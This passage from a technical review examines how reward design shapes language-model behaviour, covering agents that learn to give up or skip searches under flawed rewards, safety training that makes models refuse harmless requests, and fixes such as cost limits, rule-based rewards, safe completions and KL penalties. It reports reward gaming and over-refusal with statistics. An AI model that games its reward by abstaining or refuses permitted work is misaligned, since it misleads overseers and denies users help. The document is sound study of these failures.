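In some other cases from 2025 and 2026, models got the same reward for giving up as for trying and failing. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions using a search engine. Their F1 reward gave partial credit for answers that shared words with the correct one. When training collapsed, the models answered a much smaller share of the questions, while their accuracy on those they answered stayed fairly stable.

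Xu and colleagues attribute the collapse to a reward that gave zero to both missing and wrong answers. This can't be the full explanation, because any answer with some chance of being right earns more on average than no answer, and training was more stable with the exact-match reward, which also scores missing and wrong answers equally. Scoring them equally probably allowed the collapse to continue but did not start it.

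Xu and colleagues removed the collapse by subtracting 0.1 from the reward if the agent gave no answer and 0.1 if it ran no search. The 7-billion-parameter model's average exact-match accuracy rose from 0.391 to 0.429, slightly above the 0.422 it achieved when trained with the exact-match reward. They introduced both penalties at the same time, so it isn't clear how much each one helped.

An agent can also skip part of the work and still answer. In one training run in *MultiAgent-OPD* (2026), the reward for a search agent depended on the final answer. Between steps 300 and 400, the share of the agent's runs with no search rose from 0.5% to 100%. The share with a final answer also rose, from 49.9% to 99.3%, but accuracy fell from 26.0% to 21.8%. Someone watching only the answer rate would have thought the agent was improving. The experiment doesn't isolate the cause of these changes, and no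 penalty obviously explains them.

Penalising a failed episode can also penalise the actions in it that worked. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) studies a version of GRPO that gives every token in an episode the same advantage. If a tool call works but the final answer is wrong, training still makes that call less likely. Failed episodes contained more tool-call tokens per turn than successful ones, so the total credit for tool calls was negative in most batches. The 3-billion-parameter model tested kept calling tools about as often, but fewer of its calls ran successfully.

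### Repairs and the faults they cause

Before changing the reward, a developer should check whether the agent is avoiding the task, because a penalty for empty submissions would not fix a faulty editing interface. *CODESTRUCT* (2026) links coding agents' empty submissions to problems such as repeated invalid edits. With a better editing interface, GPT-5-nano's empty submissions fell from 233 to 36 and its accuracy rose by 20.8 percentage points.

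If the agent is avoiding the task, the most direct repair is to penalise the escape. With +1 for success and −1 for failure, the size of the penalty sets the break-even rate:

| Reward for no attempt | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% |
| −0.5 | 25% |
| −1 | 0% |

If stopping is scored −1, an attempt with a 1% chance of success is better than stopping. That may be fine when a failed attempt wastes only computing time. *RetroAgent* (2026), which plans how to make molecules, gives −1 for a failed search and −1.5 for an episode with no valid tool call. An agent that can delete files should need a higher chance of success before an attempt is better than stopping, or it will learn to make reckless attempts. The penalty can also encourage useless attempts. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) deducts 0.5 for submitting no edit but only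 0.25 for submitting one that can't be applied.

A penalty for stopping can also punish an agent for stopping correctly. For example, an agent told to click a red button when every visible button is blue should end the task (*Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?*, 2026). *MobileGUI-RL* (2025), which says that phone agents often learn to give up early on hard tasks, penalises failure in proportion to the steps left unused. The limit is 25 steps, so an agent that fails after five receives 80% of the maximum penalty, while one that fails at step 25 receives none. On an impossible task, the agent would therefore do best to use every step. The developers reduced this risk by training only on tasks that an agent could complete in simulation, which were 436 of the 1,251 candidates.

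The reward for a clarifying question can depend on whether the question was needed. *PACT* (2026), a system for robots that work with people, gives 1 for correctly going ahead without asking and −1 for wrongly doing so. A needed question earns 1 − c and a needless one −c, where c is the penalty for asking. If c is 0.1, asking earns more on average when the chance that the question is needed exceeds about 37%. Someone has to judge which questions were needed to assign these rewards.

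Discounting, which shrinks the final reward with each extra step, avoids that judgment. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) uses it to stop an agent from asking questions indefinitely. Discounting works only if the expected reward is positive, because it also shrinks penalties, so an agent that is likely to fail does better by delaying.

Another option is to increase the reward for completion. Raising it from +1 to +3 lowers the break-even rate from 50% to 25%. The reward must be for finished work, because rewarding activity can stop an agent from finishing. In *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), one reward for a chemistry agent rewarded the required tool calls and did not penalise extra ones. The agent made about 18 calls per question when about three were needed, and 97% of its episodes ran out of budget without an answer. Adding a term for the share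 of calls that were needed fixed this. Rewarding only correct final answers carries a different risk. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) suggests that it makes guessing and checking a better strategy than giving up, but no training experiment has tested this conjecture.

The developer can also set a minimum number of attempts. In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026), the software around a coding agent forces up to two edit attempts if an episode would otherwise end with no change. This rule takes effect immediately but doesn't change the weights, so the agent may go back to making no edits if the developer removes it. If the minimum is part of the reward, the agent may meet it without doing useful work. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) warns that an agent can satisfy a rule requiring repeated fixes by rerunning the same test command, and adds a penalty for this.

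### Why a regulariser only slows the shift

A KL penalty doesn't change the reward for any of these endings. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) give the usual objective as the average reward minus β · KL(policy || reference), where β sets the strength of the penalty.

If the reference model makes no attempt 1% of the time on the earlier task with a 30% success rate, a policy that never tries gains about 0.4 in reward, and its KL(policy || reference) is ln 100, or about 4.6. With β at 0.001, the value that failed to prevent the collapse in Bottman and Oblomkov's experiment, the penalty is less than 0.005. Raising β to 0.1 makes the penalty 0.46, which outweighs the gain from never trying. But a partial shift towards silence still improves the objective, and the best policy makes no attempt about 36% of the time. A stronger penalty would reduce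 that share further, but it would also limit useful learning.

A lower learning rate or an earlier stop limits how far the model moves but doesn't change the direction. Wang and colleagues say the same of reward hacking in general, that reducing optimisation pressure doesn't fix an unreliable reward. If the developer resumes training with the same reward, the model will keep moving towards not answering on the tasks it usually fails.

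## Safety training that refuses harmless requests

A harmlessness score is highest for a reply with nothing harmful in it, and the easiest way to write such a reply is to say almost nothing. "I can't answer that" gets the highest score on any prompt. A real answer can at best match that score, and gets a lower one whenever the scorer judges part of it harmful. By the expected-reward condition, the expected reward for refusing is therefore at least as high as for answering, unless another part of the reward depends on helpfulness.

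Developers want a safety-trained model to refuse harmful requests, and it often does so with one stock sentence. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, collected 144 replies in which GPT-4o refused without giving a reason, and 72% of them were identical. A model over-refuses when it also treats harmless requests as harmful.

A single word can be enough to make a model refuse a harmless request. Suppose a training set has 1,000 harmful prompts, 300 of which contain the word "kill", and 9,000 harmless prompts, nine of which contain it. Of the prompts with "kill", 97% are harmful (300 of 309). A model that refuses whenever the word appears will rarely lose reward in training, but it will wrongly refuse almost every time a programmer asks how to kill a process.

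*XSTest* (2023), which introduced the test set of the same name, uses the term "lexical overfitting" to mean that models are too sensitive to certain safety-related words. One version of Llama 2 dismissed questions about how to blow up a balloon or hammer in a tack as "not meaningful", while another answered them readily.

The stock refusal sentence seems to make the problem worse. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on safety examples whose replies contained a stock refusal sentence, the reasons for refusing, or both. With the sentence alone, the model answered 48% of XSTest's safe prompts after 256 examples and only 16% after 2,048. With the reasons alone, it answered 71% after both 256 and 1,024 examples, and it complied with at most 6% of the prompts in either of two harmful sets. When the stock sentence came before the reasons, the model answered only 36% to 39% of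 the safe prompts. The reasons are specific to each request, so the model is less likely to repeat them on other requests than it is a stock reply.

### History: evasive assistants, 2022 to 2024

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes over-refusal in one of Anthropic's first assistants. The training used separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. For harmlessness, paid workers tried to provoke harmful replies and then picked the more harmful of two. Their choices taught the reward model what to avoid, but gave it no examples of a really good reply to a harmful request. Many early models gave the same exaggerated reply to every remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to anyone who expressed any displeasure.

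Bai and colleagues concluded that training had optimised too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. The model could easily learn to reply "I can't answer that", because it only had to recognise harmful requests, and that reply was hard to improve on. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed this. The share mattered because preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted so strongly that a reward model trained on one did much worse than chance at predicting the other. Larger reward models were less affected by this conflict. Raising the weight on harmlessness from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

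Eight months later, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, traced the evasive replies to the workers, who had rewarded evasiveness when prompts were harmful. They wanted an assistant that would still decline such requests but explain its objections. They had a model criticise and rewrite its own harmful replies, then fine-tuned on the rewrites. A model then judged each pair of replies by one of 16 written principles, and these judgements replaced the human labels for harmlessness.

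*Constitutional AI* reports that the assistant trained this way was virtually never evasive. The human evaluation was somewhat biased in its favour, because workers were now told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, which lowered the older assistant's scores. With too much training, the model also began to answer provocative prompts with a new stock phrase, "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction and capping the confidence of the comparison labels both seemed to help.

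*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an open family of chat models, compares six versions trained on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples and between 0% and 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. Versions trained on more safety data refused legitimate prompts more often. Even with all the safety data, however, the model refused only about 0.05% of ordinary helpfulness prompts.

The false refusal rate was much higher on 210 borderline prompts, which looked adversarial but were safe, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. As safety data grew, the average helpfulness score stayed about the same, so a developer watching only that score would have missed the change in refusals. Meta also generated safety examples by putting a safety instruction before a prompt, then trained the model to give the resulting reply without the instruction. It found that this could cause false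 refusals on ordinary prompts, so it used the method only on adversarial prompts, and only where its safety reward model scored the new reply higher than the original.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a trade-off between the violation rate, which is how often replies break the safety policy, and the false-refusal rate. Meta tried different mixes of safety and helpfulness data and plotted both rates for each. To be about as safe as the 70-billion-parameter model, the 8-billion one needed a higher proportion of safety data. Since more safety data had raised false refusals in Llama 2, small models probably face a harder trade-off. To reduce false refusals, Meta added borderline prompts with helpful answers, using proportionally more of them in the most difficult risk areas.

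### What the test sets measure

XSTest consists of 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. One of the safe prompts asks about Harry Potter's criminal history. The score is the share of safe prompts that a model refuses, which makes the test easy to run and understand.

XSTest is now too easy for many models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) ran six models on 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets and found that models could hardly score any better on the classic over-refusal sets. XSTest is also too small to compare good models, since models with true over-refusal rates of 0.05% and 0.2% would usually both score zero.

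*OR-Bench* (2024) generates its prompts automatically, which makes a large test possible. Someone still has to check that the prompts are harmless, since refusing a harmful one isn't a fault. The benchmark counts a refusal as over-refusal if a safe and plausible answer was possible. That definition includes borderline requests, such as a shop owner asking which shoplifting methods to look out for.

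The choice of test can change which model looks better. *aiXamine* (2025), a platform for testing model safety, scored models out of 100 for answering safe prompts. DeepSeek Chat got 93.8 on OR-Bench but 68.4 on XSTest, while Gemini 2.0 Flash got 64.5 on OR-Bench and 89.1 on XSTest. A developer should therefore use more than one test.

Most tests also classify each reply as either refusal or compliance, although the best reply to a sensitive question may be a partial answer. *FalseReject* (2025) adds a third label, safe partial compliance, for replies that engage with the request but leave out harmful content. Its combined score counts partial compliance as a success on both harmless and toxic prompts. A model that gave a safe partial answer to every prompt would score 100% on both, so it is better to report the rate of each label separately.

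Automatic graders can also miss evasive replies. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), Claude models often steered people who made worrying requests towards support services, and the grader recorded this as engagement. The same grader would probably count an unhelpful redirection as an answer when the request was harmless.

Tests that use single typed questions miss refusals that depend on context. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) asked models to take on a social or demographic persona before doing routine text-labelling tasks. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model refused 7.7% of the time when judging politeness and 13.2% when judging offensiveness. Newer Llama and Qwen models did better than their predecessors, but Gemma 2 did worse than the first Gemma models. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tested models that take audio input and found over-refusal rates of 48.8% for Qwen3-Omni and 45.4% for MiMo-V2-Omni.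 Adding a written description of the background lowered the average rate for every model, which suggests many refusals came from misjudging the situation.

### Over-refusal rates in 2026

Over-refusal rates still vary widely between models. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) audited 21 models and found rates on OR-Bench from 0.26% to 40.70%. Many of the refused prompts concerned persuasion, political disagreement or other socially sensitive topics. Llama-3-8B, for example, replied that it could not create a website featuring "debatable content".

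Developers of frontier models report much lower rates on their own tests. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on one of the safety reports (system cards) that Anthropic publishes with new models, reports that Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests, Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.05% and Opus 4.1 refused 0.13%. These figures aren't comparable with the audit's because the prompts and graders differ.

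Anthropic's 2026 cards report similarly low over-refusal for its newer models. Anthropic places Claude Opus 5 among the recent models that refuse harmless requests least often, and *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of that model's card, describes its over-refusal as very low. The exception is computer security. In security tests in the coding tool Claude Code, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

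These are the models' own refusals and exclude classifier blocks, which have their own stop codes. Fable 5's classifiers pass cybersecurity requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity for Fable 5.1, and that the model's classifiers will keep blocking some harmless or borderline uses. The new classifiers produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. A security engineer may therefore find Fable 5.1 more restrictive than Opus 5 even if the underlying model refuses no more often.

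### Adding harmless prompts that look harmful

The most direct fix is to add harmless prompts that contain the cue words. In the imaginary training set above, adding 300 harmless prompts that contain "kill" lowers the share of "kill" prompts that are harmful from 97% to 49%. The word is then almost useless for predicting harm, so the model has to use the rest of the sentence.

Including harmless prompts in safety training helps only if the reward gives refusals of them a low score. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI report that their first model trained on human safety labels had a perfect safety score but refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation set. The human comparisons contained too few low-rated refusals of harmless prompts, so the reward model had not learned to score such refusals low. After the team repaired the data,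 the model still refused about 15% of harmless prompts.

The ratio of prompts that call for refusal to prompts that call for an answer also matters. Mu and colleagues varied this ratio and saw a clear trade-off between safety and over-refusal. Their main runs used equal numbers of both kinds of prompt.

*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) penalises refusals through the reward for harmless prompts, which is the average of two scores. A reward model that favours helpful answers gives one score, and GPT-5-mini gives the other by judging whether the reply is a refusal. GPT-5-mini looks for direct phrases such as "I'm sorry, I can't do that", so a vague reply could pass, but it should then get a lower score for helpfulness.

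### A limit on harm instead of a reward for harmlessness

Mixing helpfulness and harmlessness into one score means that a very safe reply can make up for being useless. *Safe RLHF* (2023) separates them. It trains a reward model r on judgments of helpfulness and a cost model c on judgments of harm, then looks for the most helpful policy whose average cost stays within a limit d. As *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) sets it out, with different symbols, the objective is:

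maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(policy || reference), subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ d

Here x is a prompt, y is the policy's response and the middle term is the usual KL penalty. Training can't apply the limit directly, so it uses a multiplier λ, which acts as a price on harm. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the resulting quantity, leaving out the KL penalty, as:

L(θ, λ) = E[r(x, y) − λ(c(x, y) − d)]

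The algorithm updates the model's weights θ to raise this quantity, then updates λ, and repeats. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a version for models that also take images, gives the rule for λ:

ln λₖ₊₁ = ln λₖ + α · λₖ · J_C

α is a step size, and J_C is a running estimate of how far the average cost is above the limit. If replies are too harmful, J_C is positive and λ rises. If they are safer than required, λ falls and helpfulness counts for more. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) shows that the training code also divides the combined loss by 1 + λ, which stops updates from growing as λ does. Safe RLHF adds half of the KL penalty to each of the two scores, so that after this division the penalty keeps the same weight whatever λ is.

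The advantage over a harmlessness reward is that extra caution earns nothing once the limit is met. Whether this prevents over-refusal depends on the cost model, as a calculation with invented values shows. Suppose a refusal has zero reward and zero cost:

| Request | Reward for answering | Cost of answering | Refusing scores higher if λ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2 | 5 | 0.4 |
| Harmless, judged correctly | 2 | 0.1 | 20 |
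| Harmless, but the word "kill" misleads the cost model | 2 | 2 | 1 |

If λ settles at 0.8, the model scores highest by refusing the harmful request and answering the other two. If a stricter limit pushes λ up to 3, it scores highest by also refusing the question about killing a process. Developers using this method should therefore run the cost model on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones before training. They should also log λ during training, because a λ that keeps climbing may mean that the policy can meet the limit only by refusing.

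The limit also applies to the average across replies, so a model can meet it and still give a few very harmful ones. A later method, HC-RLHF, replaces the average with a high-confidence guarantee. This makes the safety requirement stricter, and it doesn't correct a cost model that scores killing a process like killing a person.

### Rewards for the form of a reply

Mu and colleagues kept a single total reward but made the safety part much more specific. They broke OpenAI's policy into short true-or-false statements about a reply, such as "contains a short apology", "refuses", "is judgmental" and "complies". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true. Rules then rank replies for each type of request. For a request that the model should refuse, a brief and polite refusal ranks above a judgmental one, and compliance ranks last. For a harmless request, any reply that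 doesn't comply ranks last.

The total reward adds these estimates to an ordinary helpfulness score:

R_total = R_helpful + Σᵢ wᵢ φᵢ

Each φᵢ is one of the probabilities, or a combination of them, and wᵢ is its weight. To choose the weights, the team generated four replies of differing quality for each of about 6,700 prompts, and penalised any pair in which the better reply did not score at least one point higher than the worse one. There were only about 20 weights for each type of request, so fitting them took minutes on a laptop. People labelled only 518 replies, which the team used to refine the grading model's instructions.

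The experiment compared three large models. One trained only on helpfulness data, one also used human safety labels, and one used the rules:

| Training | Safe replies, human evaluation | Harmless prompts answered, human evaluation | XSTest safe prompts answered | Safe replies to unsafe WildChat prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 99.5% | 69.3% |
| Human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 95.5% | 99.8% |
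| Rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 99.5% | 96.0% |

The rules recovered most of the lost helpfulness but made the model somewhat less safe. On unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, the model trained with rules gave an unsafe reply about 4% of the time, against 0.2% for the model trained on human labels. Mu and colleagues prefer the rules because they give a higher combined score (97.1 against 91.7), which weights safety and helpfulness equally. A developer who considers an unsafe reply far worse than a needless refusal could reasonably choose the other model. The table also shows that XSTest can understate needless refusals, since the model trained on human labels refused 4.5% of XSTest's safe prompts but about 15% in the human evaluation.

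Rules can also correct an existing reward model. Adding them to the reward model trained on human labels cut over-refusals by 16%. But the method needs a capable grader. The smallest grading model judged only 44% of the statements correctly, against 94% for the largest, and larger graders led to less over-refusal. The rules also assign every request to a type with one correct kind of reply, which doesn't suit a question that deserves a partial answer.

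### Safe completions

OpenAI's next approach scores the content of the reply, not whether the model should have refused. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain why in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. OpenAI's earlier model o3 refused a request for details of a circuit for igniting pyrotechnics, but fully answered a more neutrally worded request for the same information. OpenAI had trained it to judge requests by their apparent intent, which is a poor guide when honest and malicious users ask for the same thing.

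The new training begins with examples in which the model answers harmless requests in full, gives general guidance where the details would be dangerous, and otherwise declines with a reason and some alternatives. OpenAI also changed its policy to focus on whether the reply would make harm materially easier, instead of whether the user is seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing.

Reinforcement learning then uses the reward r = h × s. Both scores run from 0 to 1. The safety score s drops with the severity of any violation, and the helpfulness score h gives credit for meeting the request or for offering useful alternatives. Some invented scores for a question with both legitimate and dangerous uses show the effect:

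| Reply | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| General explanation without the dangerous details | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Bare refusal | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.05 |

Multiplying the scores removes the advantage of saying nothing, because a perfectly safe but useless reply earns almost zero. It also makes training less sensitive to false alarms. Suppose a full answer to a harmless question has h = 1, but the safety scorer sometimes wrongly gives it s = 0. With the values above, a bare refusal earns more on average than the full answer only if the scorer is wrong more than 95% of the time. For a refusal with alternatives, the threshold is 60%. Under a reward for harmlessness alone, any false alarms would favour refusing.

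Yuan and colleagues compared two otherwise matched models, one trained on safe completions and one trained to refuse, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The first model was safer on requests with both good and bad uses, and about as safe on the rest. Its safe replies scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale when requests were malicious, but only slightly higher when they were harmless. Human reviewers judged 90% of the first model's replies safe, against 87% for the second. They found the first model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

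The released models, GPT-5 Thinking and o3, showed a similar pattern, although they differ in much more than safety training. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

OpenAI was testing its own method, and the results are stronger evidence that refusals improved than that needless refusals became less common. The largest gain came on malicious requests, where the new model explained its refusals instead of just refusing. In the matched comparison, the new model was also slightly less safe on malicious requests about wrongdoing, though OpenAI thinks the extra failures were mostly less severe. A developer whose model refuses questions about killing processes should probably start by training it on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and use safe completions for subjects such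 as virology, where a student and an attacker might ask the same question.

### How much over-refusal is acceptable?

Part of the disagreement comes down to arithmetic. Suppose a fraction q of the requests on some topic are malicious, an answer does harm H when the request is malicious, and it brings a benefit B when the request is legitimate. Refusing all of them is better than answering all of them if:

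q · H > (1 − q) · B

If one request in 1,000 is malicious, refusing them all is justified only if the harm from answering the malicious one is more than 999 times the benefit of answering an honest one. Only harm that the answer adds should count, since an attacker may be able to find the information elsewhere. Instructions for killing a computer process add essentially no harm, so refusing to give them isn't justified. For help with a biological weapon, the added harm could be large enough to justify refusing many honest people.

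Developers have used this kind of reasoning to defend recent restrictions in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its protections for that reason, and Anthropic explained the wide margin on Fable 5.1 in a similar way. Refusals may also be easier to accept if they are rare and confined to dangerous subjects. The commentary on Opus 4.5 calls the model's 0.23% refusal rate acceptable, partly because the refusals fell in sensitive areas and partly because users can often get an answer by explaining themselves.

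Some evidence suggests that heavy refusal doesn't reliably make models safer. Across the 21 models in *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff*, how often a model refused harmless requests was almost uncorrelated with how often it complied with harmful ones (r = −0.032). Some models rarely did either. Refusing can also reduce safety when the person refused is trying to fix a vulnerability.

The correlation is across models from different developers, trained on different data, so it doesn't show that over-refusal can always be reduced without making a model less safe. Mu and colleagues changed the balance of prompts within one training method and did find a trade-off. A model that refuses 40% of harmless prompts can almost certainly improve without becoming more dangerous, since other models have done so. For a model already among the best on both measures, fewer refusals may well mean more harmful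 answers.

Giving different users different levels of access changes q. The Next Web (2026) reports that the public version of Astra refuses to write code demonstrating that a vulnerability can be exploited, while OpenAI plans to give vetted security teams a version that refuses fewer legitimate defensive requests. If vetting works, malicious requests become much rarer among the vetted teams, and the same refusals are harder to justify. Vetting does not help a student or an independent researcher who has a harmless question but cannot join the programme.

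## The KL penalty and how to set it

With a KL penalty, training maximises the average reward minus a charge for drifting from a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the starting model:

J = E[r(y)] − β · KL(policy || reference)

KL(policy || reference) = E[ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

Both averages are over responses y that the policy generates for a prompt. π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities of a response under the policy and the reference model, and r(y) is its reward. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero if the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to responses that are rare under the reference model. It is measured in nats if the logarithms are natural. β sets how much is subtracted from the average reward for each nat of divergence, so β = 0.1 subtracts 0.1 per nat.

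### The best policy under the penalty

Reward alone pushes a policy towards its single highest-scoring response. Korbak and colleagues point out that better exploration wouldn't help, because the same thing would happen if training sampled every possible text equally often. With the penalty, the best policy is instead:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why this policy is the best, take logarithms and rearrange:

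r(y) = β · ln(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β · ln Z

Putting this expression for r(y) into the objective gives:

J = β · ln Z − β · KL(policy || π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are the same, so J is highest when the policy equals π*. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior belief and exp(r/β) as the evidence.

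Suppose a reference model refuses 2% of harmless prompts, and a faulty reward gives a refusal 0.2 more than an answer. The formula then multiplies the reference model's odds of refusing, which are 0.02 to 0.98, by exp(0.2/β):

| β | Odds of refusing multiplied by | Best policy's refusal rate | KL from the reference, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 5% | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 13% | 0.14 |
| 0.05 | 55 | 53% | 1.4 |
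| 0.02 | 22,000 | 99.8% | 3.9 |

The penalty keeps a rare behaviour rare only while the reward gap is not too large relative to β. At β = 0.1 the gap is twice β and refusals stay in the minority, but at β = 0.02 it is ten times β and the model refuses almost everything. The change is abrupt because the odds of refusal grow exponentially with the ratio of the gap to β.

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) give a formula for the turning point, the β at which two responses become equally likely: the difference in reward divided by the difference in log-probability under the reference. They tested it on a toy problem with two good responses, a common one with a reward of 0.75 and a rare one with a reward of 1. The formula predicts a switch at β = 0.132, and the trained policy changed its preference between 0.15 and 0.10.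 For the refusal example, the turning point is 0.2 / ln(0.98/0.02), or about 0.051.

Developers often use much smaller values of β. Bottman and Oblomkov used 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common. At that value, if two responses start out equally likely and one has a reward 0.1 higher, it becomes about 10⁴³ times more probable than the other.

A KL penalty can keep every response possible and still leave an assistant that is unusable because it almost never answers. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) seems to contradict this by concluding that KL regularisation prevents mode collapse, but its proof shows only that the best policy gives some probability to every action the reference model might take. That is true of every row in the table, including the last, where the model answers one harmless prompt in 450.

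### Why total refusal is cheap

If a model refused every prompt in the example using the reference model's own refusals, its KL(policy || reference) would be at most ln(1/0.02), about 3.9 nats. At β = 0.02 the penalty is 0.08, while the extra refusals add 0.196 to the reward. Repeating one stock sentence that makes up half of the reference model's refusals would increase the KL by only ln 2, or 0.7 nats.

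Empty turns are also cheap. If the reference model ends its reply immediately once in 10,000 prompts, doing so every time costs 9.2 nats. A 500-token answer that drifts by only 0.02 nats per token costs 10. The penalty can therefore charge more for small changes throughout a long answer than for deleting it. (This comparison reverses if the training code averages the penalty over the tokens of each response instead of adding it up.)

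*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) argues that KL regularisation protects a model's reasoning because the KL penalty for a collapse grows with the length of the reasoning. This assumes that the collapsed model diverges from the reference at a constant fraction of its tokens. An empty turn diverges at only one token, however long the missing answer would have been, so this protection does not apply to it.

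A reference model may give some probability to behaviour absent from its training data. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) explain in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a good imitator can't be sure what people would do in an unfamiliar situation, so it has to leave some probability for simple actions they would never take. Reinforcement learning can then amplify those actions. For an idealised imitator, they prove that after an unprecedented event, a policy can earn nearly the maximum reward with only a small KL divergence from the imitator. The bound depends on how simple the event and the reward are to describe, not on how careful the imitated people were. When they fine-tuned language models under total KL budgets of 10 and 20, the models tended to give empty responses.

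A policy can stay close to the reference model and still differ from the people that model imitates. Suppose careful human writers never refuse a harmless request, while the reference model refuses 2% of them. A policy identical to the reference has a KL penalty of zero, yet KL(policy || human writers) is infinite. A developer who wants to keep over-refusal low should therefore measure the reference model's refusal rate on harmless requests before training starts.

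### The two directions of KL

KL divergence isn't symmetric. KL(policy || reference) averages over the policy's responses, so responses the policy no longer gives hardly affect it. KL(reference || policy) averages over the reference model's responses, so it rises without limit as the policy stops giving them. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) proves the same property for supervised fine-tuning, which minimises KL(data || policy).

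In the refusal example, a policy that refuses half the time has a KL(policy || reference) of 1.3 nats and a KL(reference || policy) of 0.6 nats. If it answers only one prompt in a million, KL(policy || reference) rises to 3.9 nats and KL(reference || policy) to 13.4. KL(reference || policy) therefore penalises a partial shift less than KL(policy || reference) does, but it penalises a complete collapse more.

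It also has a different best policy, which GX-Chen and colleagues give as:

π*(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Applying both formulas to the example gives these refusal rates:

| β | Penalty averaged over the policy's responses | Penalty averaged over the reference's responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 13% | 52% |
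| 0.05 | 53% | 76% |
| 0.02 | 99.8% | 90% |
| 0.001 | Almost exactly 100% | 99.5% |

Switching to KL(reference || policy) makes refusals more common at high β and less common at low β. Even at β = 0.001, the model answers one prompt in 200, so training has some answers to learn from. But a model that refuses 90% of harmless prompts is no more useful than one that refuses them all, so the switch doesn't make up for a badly chosen β.

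Textbooks often describe KL(policy || reference) as "mode-seeking", meaning it settles on one kind of response, and KL(reference || policy) as "mass-covering". According to GX-Chen and colleagues, this intuition comes from fitting simple distributions that can't match their target. A language model is flexible enough to match its target closely, so variety depends mainly on β, the rewards and the reference probabilities. In a test on mathematics problems, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that KL(policy || reference) worked better, probably because KL(reference || policy) kept the model's outputs too random.

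Most papers on language models call KL(policy || reference) the "reverse" KL and KL(reference || policy) the "forward" KL. The names depend on which distribution the writer treats as the target, so a writer who treats the policy as the target will swap them. Papers may also use "reverse" for KL(policy || π*), which measures the distance to the best policy rather than to the reference. Checking the order of the arguments in the formula and the code is safer than relying on the name.

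### Where the penalty enters the code

Nobody can add up a divergence over every possible response, so training code estimates it from the sampled ones. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compare the two most common estimators. For each token they are:

K1 = ln(π / π_ref)

K3 = ρ − 1 − ln ρ, where ρ = π_ref / π

Suppose the first token decides whether the model refuses, and training has raised the refusal rate from 2% to 50%. The K1 estimate of the KL divergence is then 3.2 for a refusal and −0.7 for an answer, while the K3 estimate is 2.3 for a refusal and 0.3 for an answer. Both estimates average 1.27, the true divergence, but many developers prefer K3 because it varies less and is never negative.

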